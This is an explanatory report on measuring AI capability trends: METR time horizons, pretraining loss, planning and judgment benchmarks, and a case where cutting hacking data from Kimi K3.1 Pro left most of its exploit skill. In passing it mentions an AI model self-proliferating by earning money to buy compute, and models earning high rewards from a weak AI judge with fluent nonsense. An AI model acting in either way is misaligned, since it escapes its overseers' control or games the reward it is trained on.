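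The WeirdML result complicates a simple division by subject, because WeirdML is also a programming test with results that a program can check. It is unusual in giving models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. If that explains the steady trend, gains in programming did not fully carry over even to programming under different conditions. The evidence is thin, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

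A recent case from a single company comes closer to an experiment. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download and run. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

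The gain over Kimi K3 was 47.7 percentage points with the cuts and would have been 57.2 without them, so about 83% of the gain remained. On the logistic scale of item response theory, which allows for the ceiling on scores, the share is 73%. By either measure, most of the improvement in hacking did not depend on the material Moonshot removed.

The most likely explanation is that exploiting a flaw uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out what it will do with strange input and testing one idea after another. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Better general skill with software would then also make the model better at hacking.

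The shared base also limits the conclusion. Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so it had learned a lot about hacking, and the new training may have taught its successor to use that knowledge better. A model that had not been trained on such material might have gained much less. Hacking and programming are also closely related. The case is good evidence that a gain in software skill can raise a dangerous capability that the developer tried to hold back, but poor evidence that the same training would improve legal reasoning or the choice of research questions.

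### Pretraining loss as a measure of general progress

Benchmarks cover only the tasks someone has turned into a test. Researchers can also look for general progress by measuring how well a model predicts ordinary text or code. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In post-training, which now includes a lot of reinforcement learning, it learns to follow instructions, solve problems and act as an agent.

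Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage. Testers take text that the model has not seen and look at the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss, L, of 0.69. Its perplexity, exp(L), would be 2, so it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better.

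In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that AI companies should use perplexity as a shared measure. In his view, most of the techniques developers use only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Such a predictor is also a compressor, because text to which it assigns a higher probability takes fewer bits to store. A token with a probability of one half needs one bit, and a token with a probability of one quarter needs two.

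Loss has an advantage over benchmarks for judging generality, because anything that helps predict the text lowers it, including knowledge of facts, a feel for style and the ability to follow an argument. It has no pass mark or list of chosen skills. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

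Kaplan's comparison of loss with capability scores shows how much this leaves out. The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

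GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but they are 22 points apart on the AECI, a wider gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public ECI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI gives o1 and o3 similar scores, 142.7 and 147.1, so the pattern does not seem to be specific to Anthropic's index. It also appears in Anthropic's own models, as Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

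GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet it scored 12 points below o3. Loss still mattered, because GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. Better pretraining raises the minimum, and post-training can add a lot to it. Epoch AI found that OpenAI could have outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute by doing more post-training, although this takes a lot of experimentation and high-quality data.

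These figures count against the claim that progress in prediction is the main source of new capabilities, at least from GPT-4o to o3. They do not show whether o3's gain was general. Reinforcement learning concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and the ECI gives those tasks a lot of weight, so part of the 22 points may come from developers training models on the kinds of tasks the index measures. The Kimi case suggests that such gains spread to related tasks. To find out how much further they spread, researchers would need to compare the same models on work that developers had not trained them for and that no program can grade.

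Loss is also an imperfect measure of general progress, partly because it depends on the text used. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measures it on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. A lower loss could therefore mean that a model has become better at predicting code in particular. Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text, and Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and each has a total loss of 900 on it, the model that divides it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and the one that divides it into 1,200 has a loss of 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies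 would also have to use the same text, so for now only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable.

Cotra and colleagues analyzed 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. When capability indices accelerated in 2024, loss changed little, so the gains may have come mostly from a few kinds of checkable task. The recent fall in loss is harder to explain that way, because reinforcement learning does not affect this measure. The models are getting better at prediction itself, which is a stronger sign of general progress, provided that the improvement extends beyond OpenAI's code.

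## Inferring autonomy from the length of tasks completed

A model can get better at predicting text, or at answering many kinds of test question, and still be unable to finish a long piece of work by itself. To infer autonomy, we need tests in which the model has to decide what to do next and notice when something has gone wrong. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

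### Tasks, people, agents and a curve

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to try to make a tool for testing trading strategies thirty times faster. A program scores every task.

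METR bases the length of a task on how long people take to complete it. It hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the longer tasks, and paid bonuses for success and speed. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and after four hours give a length of two hours. METR excludes failed attempts, although only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

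AI agents then attempt each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people. An attempt either succeeds or fails, so partial progress on a hard task usually counts for nothing. The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as in item response theory, but it measures a task's difficulty by human working time instead of estimating it from the models' results.

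Suppose a model has a horizon of 64 minutes and b is 0.6. On a 64-minute task, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. A 16-minute task is two doublings shorter, which raises the chance to 77%. The chance is 92% on a 4-minute task and 23% on a 256-minute task.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting P to 0.8 gives b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by b, which is 0.6, gives 2.3 doublings, a factor of about five. This model's 80% horizon is therefore 13 minutes. Real models show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

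### From one hour to a work week

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best models when Kwa and colleagues published their results in March 2025. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249). They trusted this trend more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI models lengthens all their horizons but has little effect on the doubling time.

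METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision from January, increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The 50% horizons of several models changed noticeably:

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Confidence interval, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
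| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 5.7 doublings apart on the original tasks and 6.5 apart on the revised ones. With the revised tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the mix of tasks had changed. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, so later figures differ again. Lewis, for example, gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

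By then the best models were solving most of the long tasks too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the revised set nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about sixteen months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally, but still concluded that a January median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 had been much too conservative. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

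METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months.

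The two results are consistent. The length of tasks completed rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. That is 5.3 doublings in about a year and a half, or one every three and a half months.

The update also includes METR's own capability index, the MCI. An index fitted to models' results does not require data on how long tasks take humans, so it can be useful where time horizons work poorly.

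If the new pace continued, the best models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) after two more doublings, in spring 2027. Kwa and colleagues had originally projected a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, they calculated that reaching one month would take 4.8 years. It would take 0.6 years longer if every horizon were really half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long. A flaw in the method therefore affects forecasts much more if it distorts the growth rate than if it makes every horizon too long by the same factor.

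### What a horizon does not mean

Time horizons use human completion time to measure a task's difficulty, so a 40-hour horizon does not mean that a model can run unattended for 40 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent that ran for a month would not necessarily have a long horizon either. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

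A 40-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge, so that they are fair to both the agents and the people it hires. The human times are therefore those of a new employee or an outside contractor. When Kwa and colleagues compared METR's engineers with contractors on five real issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer work, a 40-hour task would take an experienced insider between two and eight hours. Five issues are a small sample, but the ratio is so large that an employer should not treat a model's horizon as a measure of its own staff's time.

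The horizon also depends on how reliable the model has to be. If b is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about eight hours and a 99% horizon of 12 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 solved about a third of them on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kinds of task a model handles can therefore rely on it more on those than the 50% suggests, but retrying won't help with tasks it always fails.

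### Errors in the human times

Critics have pointed out that the human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, treats each time as an estimate, whereas METR treats it as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, since a professional giving up after six hours is evidence that a task takes longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

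Errors distort the estimated growth rate mainly when they vary with the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues found such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, which uses annotators' estimates of how long each item would take a programmer. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The annotators had underestimated the time needed for the easiest items in particular, which shortened the measured horizons of weaker models and exaggerated the growth.

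METR may have made the opposite mistake with its longest tasks, estimating human times that are too high, which would also make growth look too fast. As of January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. If the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra were really 20 hours instead of 40, that would remove one of the 5.3 doublings since early 2025 and lengthen the average doubling time from about 3.5 months to 4.3. Only a much larger error in the long-task estimates could bring the doubling time back to the seven months found in the original study.

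METR's published trend may also understate how fast horizons are growing, because METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, an ordinary professional would need longer for those tasks than METR recorded. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened.

The obvious remedy is to measure more long tasks. METR has said since January that it is working on them, but the obstacle is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks become more expensive to create as models improve. Kwa and colleagues assume that a Google engineer earns about $144 an hour. At that rate, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs about $5,700, and half of the attempts at much shorter tasks produced no usable time measurement.

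Even when human times are exact, doubling a task's length may not add the same difficulty for a model at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so a small improvement in ability could produce several of the doublings that followed. Fithian found that difficulty rose almost steadily over the range covered by the later rise to Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, so those doublings represent a larger improvement than the same number of earlier ones.

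### Clean tasks and messy work

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They have clear instructions and a definite finish, and most real jobs lack both. To study the effect, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that tend to make real work messier, such as limited resources, novel situations and coordination in real time. They gave each of the longer tasks one point for every feature it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

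Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8% compared with what the task's length would predict. If that relationship stayed linear, the success rate on a task with 9 points would be about half that on an average task of the same length. Nobody has tested this, because METR had no tasks that messy.

METR replies that messiness lowers performance without slowing progress. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half. This is good evidence that progress was not limited to the tidiest tasks, but weaker evidence about real work, because a program could score even the messier tasks. The open-ended tasks in the November update address this gap more directly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed them but said that much more work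 is needed. Such tasks also add to the expense that *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes, since people usually have to grade them.

Another limitation is that the tasks are mostly software tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the software horizon were 40 hours, a field with a horizon a hundred times shorter would be at 24 minutes. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that field would take two years to reach 40 hours. A software horizon is therefore most useful for judging autonomy in AI research, where much of the work is programming, and least useful for work that is mainly dealing with people.

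### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Automatic scoring may overstate what agents can do, even within software. A test suite checks whether a program behaves correctly in the cases its writers thought of, but a project's maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or violations of conventions.

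If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, the model with the 64-minute horizon would have 46% of its work accepted on 4-minute tasks and 25% on 64-minute tasks. It would have no 50% horizon at all, because its acceptance rate could never rise above 50%. A rejection rate of one half is probably too high for very short tasks, which leave little code to object to. Counting every rejection as a complete failure is also harsh, since a programmer might be able to fix a breach of conventions in a few minutes.

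To judge a gain, we need to know whether the rejection rate differs between models. On the software-repair benchmark, the old model solved 60% of the problems and the new one 75%. If maintainers reject half of each model's solutions, the accepted shares are 30% and 37.5%, so the gain shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7.5. If they still reject half of the old model's solutions but 60% of the new model's, both shares are 30% and the gain disappears. If they reject only 40% of the new model's, its share is 45% and the gain is again 15 points. A rejection rate is also more informative when the same maintainers judge human work without knowing who wrote it, because they reject some of that too.

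Recent tests also show a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index (ECI). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated 80% horizons with those seen in AI companies' own work, and finds the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam's estimates are extrapolated from ECI scores, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But the contractors in METR's experiment were up to 18 times slower than the maintainers, so a large gap between METR's scale and the work of experienced staff is to be expected.

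### Parts of autonomy outside the measure

Time horizons capture some of a model's ability to recover from errors. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 cases and GPT-4 in 8, perhaps because o1's failures came from harder tasks. Very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake. An agent that breaks a program in a test can usually try again, while one that sends a payment to the wrong account may not get the money back. A long time horizon is therefore better evidence that a model can eventually solve a problem than that people can safely let it take irreversible actions unsupervised.

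METR's original tasks also involve no other agents, and their environments change only when the agent changes them. In a real project, colleagues edit the same files, customers change their minds and services stop working. Kwa and colleagues point to a benchmark by Xu and colleagues in which agents interact with others in a fairly realistic setting. ARC-AGI-3 tests a related skill, since the player has to discover the rules by exploring. The rise in its scores during 2026 suggests that models have become better at working without instructions, though only in small games.

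Acquiring resources is the part of autonomy furthest from what METR measures. Its agents receive a computer, tools and a budget at the start, and few of the original tasks required them to conserve resources. The self-proliferation that Shevlane and colleagues describe would require a model to earn money and buy its own computing power. The Remote Labor Index covers one step of this by testing whether an AI system can do the kind of work freelancers are paid for, but the system does not have to find the clients. Andon Café comes closer, since the agent that runs it has to deal with real customers and costs. However, one business is too few to establish how often such an agent would succeed, and nobody can put its results on the same scale as a time horizon.

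## Inferring planning and judgment

An agent that finishes a week-long task must have planned in some sense, but people use the word "planning" for three abilities that need different tests. A research team with two months and a fixed number of chips needs all three. It needs formal planning, which means finding a valid sequence of steps in a known world, to schedule each experiment after the ones it depends on. It needs project management to keep the work on course when a dataset turns out to be corrupt or a colleague leaves. And it needs judgment to decide which question deserves the two months, although nobody will know for a long time whether the choice was right.

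### Finding valid steps in a known world

In a formal planning problem, the tester specifies the starting state, the goal and every permitted action. Suppose block A sits on block B, B sits on C, and the goal is to put C on A. If a robot can lift only a block with nothing on top of it, a correct plan puts A on the table, then B on the table, then C on A. A program can check any plan by carrying out the steps and comparing the result with the goal. Finding a plan can be much harder, because ten possible actions at each step allow a trillion different twelve-step sequences.

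Board-game puzzles test a similar ability to look ahead. In Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, a model reads a description of a mid-game position and submits one move, which a program compares with the single best move. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret. Because only the next move is scored, a model could sometimes find the best move by recognizing a type of position, without working out what follows.

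Five people tried a similar set of 20 puzzles for Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* and solved between 40% and 75%. A player rated 2035 did as well as one rated 2400, although the stronger player would normally take about 89% of the points in games between them. With 20 puzzles, the standard error of a score is about 10 percentage points, so small human samples like this one are only a rough standard for models.

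The best models are very good at formal planning when they have suitable tools. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games using Zeng and colleagues' harness, which let it test moves in a program before making them. Trial and error takes almost no time or resources in a simulated world, but a research team that has spent two months on a project cannot go back and spend them differently.

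### Managing a long project

The board game Earthborne Rangers is more like a project. The player explores a wilderness with a deck of 24 cards. Animals and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. A player who rushes towards a goal without first dealing with the animals therefore loses cards, which shortens the day.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses the first five days of the game, which take an experienced person two to four hours. A model plays them ten times and can take notes. Its score is how many of 21 objectives it achieves in the better of its last two playthroughs. The objectives include completing missions and unlocking rewards, and the model has to discover them for itself. Epoch AI chose the game partly because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned to play it well during training.

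In July 2026 the models hardly learned from practice, even over 30 playthroughs, according to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play, so they had about 7.7 rounds a day to the expert's 15. They also tried few kinds of deck, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. They scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level. Opus 4.8 was worse at exploring decks, trying only about a quarter as many as the older Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2.

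Epoch AI reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travel. This was not cheating, since the best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned the card to measure learning more broadly. Astra's published score comes from runs without the card. On average, the leading models now do better than the median of the 13 people who completed a study, and they occasionally match the best of them.

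A higher score in this game can come from more skill at the start or from faster learning. A model that achieves 13 objectives from the beginning gets the same score as one that improves from 8 to 13 with practice, but only the second has shown that it can adapt to unfamiliar work. Epoch AI separates these effects by giving some runs only two playthroughs, both scored, and comparing them with the longer runs. In July, the extra practice made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from it in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

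The set-up affects these results. When a model's history grows too long, the program compresses it into a summary. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, when the program did this early, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Generality Labs, an auditing organization that Epoch AI hired, concluded that the benchmark is weaker because it doesn't draw out models' full ability to learn. It suggested making models reorganize their notes at regular intervals. Epoch AI declined, saying that keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure. This seems right for project management, since a manager who needs regular reminders to update the plan is managing less well.

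Models have also improved at Slay the Spire, a much better-known card game in which chance determines many of the cards and enemies. Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen of Epoch AI report in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (2026) that models now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier, they could barely win. The results at the easiest setting alone would make the game look nearly solved.

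Unlike real projects, both games have fixed rules, and a bad run wastes only time. A business simulation can add suppliers and customers, but its designer still has to decide how they behave and what counts as success.

### Judgment without an answer key

The update that Kinniment and colleagues at METR published in November 2026 included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. A designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how the test might mislead, and no program can check either. Newsroom America reports that the staff did not consider any of the designs useful. But the ratings had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5.

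Both findings can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth the staff's time. The labels are only ordinal, so we cannot tell from them whether another year of similar progress would bring models to "clearly above" or leave them on the borderline.

The strength of the "not one" result also depends on the number of designs. If the staff had scored 20 independent designs and found none useful, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With 100 designs, the limit would be 3%. A share of 14% might be valuable to a laboratory that could generate hundreds of designs, but only if somebody could pick out the good ones without much effort, which also requires judgment.

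In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has a suitable test for this, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which it had already used to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). LMCA consists of 560 short texts that defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them.

Suppose a rater is scoring an objection to a text that argues we should spend more on preventing human extinction because future people matter as much as we do. The objection is that we cannot know what future people will want. That may be true, but they need to exist before they can want anything, so the objection only slightly weakens the position. A good rater would give it a low score even if it were eloquently written.

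Experts rated the arguments on seven dimensions, including correctness, strength and how central the objection is to the position. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Epoch AI puts the realistic maximum at about 85 because experts disagree with one another. This estimate is based on a subset of about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently.

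*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* points out that judging an argument is easier than establishing the right answer to a philosophical question, so the test grades arguments. This makes scoring possible but limits what a high score means. A model could rate other people's objections well and still choose a poor research question, because choosing one requires coming up with options and comparing them.

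### Why verifiable work is ahead

A common explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning favors tasks that a program can check. If a model makes 10,000 attempts at programming problems, a set of tests can grade them all with no human effort. If METR's staff needed 20 minutes to grade one evaluation design, grading 10,000 would take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's work. For a choice of research direction, the reward might not arrive for years.

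Developers could use an AI judge to save the experts' time, but a model trained with a bad judge could earn high rewards by writing fluent nonsense. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a model gave scores of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the worthless critiques written by other models, but to only 10% of equally worthless critiques written by people. After the judge was trained on expert ratings, it gave none of the worthless model-written critiques in one test set a score that high. The training may only have taught it to ignore a confident style, but even that would make it a better source of rewards. Developers can therefore partly overcome the lack of an automatic check.

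*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) compares tests with and without an answer key. The index combines LMCA with two other tests of reasoning about abstract questions. One has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, and Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. On LMCA, the best models were still well below the maximum. This fits the explanation, although the multiple-choice questions may simply be easier.

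The third test checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. A program can check this instantly, yet the best models score well below the maximum here too. An automatic check therefore does not guarantee good performance. It makes training easier, but developers still have to train for the skill.

Part of the gap may also come from stricter grading. METR's staff judge an evaluation by whether they would use it, which is a higher standard than passing a test suite. The maintainers who rejected half of the code that had passed the tests were similarly strict. Models would also look worse on the verifiable tasks if people graded those as strictly.

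The gap also appears in companies' own work. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original set. Faisal reports that Naam estimates the 80% time horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Researchers disagree about what this gap means. Poor judgment is one possible cause, but employees' tasks also require background knowledge that METR deliberately keeps out of its own tasks.

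### Slower progress or a later start

Judgment might improve more slowly than verifiable skills, or at the same pace but some time behind. The difference matters for forecasts because a fixed lag, such as 18 months, is the same at every level of ability, while the delay keeps growing if judgment improves at half the speed. Two ratings of evaluation designs, made a year apart, are consistent with both possibilities.

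LMCA has a longer record. Cooper and colleagues found that scores on their whole index had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. They roughly estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027. The steady rise in scores, together with the new learning gains in Earthborne Rangers, makes a fixed limit on judgment look unlikely. Extending the trend to research would be risky, though, because a model with the maximum LMCA score would only have matched a small group of experts at rating arguments.

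Faisal concludes that AI is improving far more slowly where nobody can say for certain what a good result looks like. The available measurements can't be used to compare rates of improvement because they have no common unit. METR measures verifiable work in hours of human time, evaluation designs are rated with labels such as "borderline", and LMCA uses a correlation.

The small number of judgment tasks adds to the uncertainty. A model might design evaluations badly because it does not know what METR's staff need, but still choose experiments well in a field with a large published literature. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Adding more tasks would help, especially if experts from several organizations graded them.

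### What a gain in formal planning implies

Project management includes a lot of formal planning, so a model that cannot find valid steps in a known world will probably manage projects badly. Success at formal planning is much weaker evidence that a model will manage projects well. Opus 4.8 reached 99% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the right harness, but it was also among the models that hardly learned from repeated play of Earthborne Rangers. Letting models run code did not help noticeably in the few experiments Epoch AI tried. GPT-6 Astra later did much better on both benchmarks, so the two abilities can rise together. Still, a forecaster who relied on Opus 4.8's 99% would have expected success too early.

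For judgment, a rough calculation shows how little a gain in formal planning might add. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can design evaluations METR would use. Nearly every new model improves at puzzles, so suppose that 90% of models with this ability would show a large gain in formal planning, and so would 60% of models without it. If the new model shows such a gain, the probability rises to

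0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

If it shows no such gain, the same calculation gives about 6%. These inputs are invented, but a failure on the puzzles would be more informative than a success whenever large gains are common among models that lack judgment.

METR (2026) limited its verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 to "verifiable tasks", on which it called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a contest to train a small language model quickly. Extending that verdict to deciding what to train, or why, would require evidence from tasks in which the model has to make those decisions.

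## Inferring research ability

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides research on AI into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Current benchmarks focus mainly on the software engineering that this work requires, and few test whether a model can pick an idea worth pursuing. We can judge what a gain on such a benchmark implies by comparing it with records of what AI systems do inside research organizations. AI companies began to release such records in 2026.

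### What research benchmarks test

RE-Bench, which METR released in late 2024, consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. In one, the agent has to choose the size of a language model. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a large model for a few steps or a small one for many, and some combination of size and steps gives the lowest loss. The budget is 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, but the agent may use at most 10¹⁶, a fiftieth of that, in any one experiment. It therefore has to train small models, find a pattern in their results and extrapolate. Its score depends on how close it gets to the best choice.

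This is closer to research than replicating a paper, because the agent has to design and interpret its own experiments. But METR chose the question, and a program can score the answer.

METR also had 61 human experts try the problems for eight hours at a time. When both had two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents tested ideas more than ten times as fast as people but gained less from extra time, so a comparison at two hours alone would have greatly overstated their ability.

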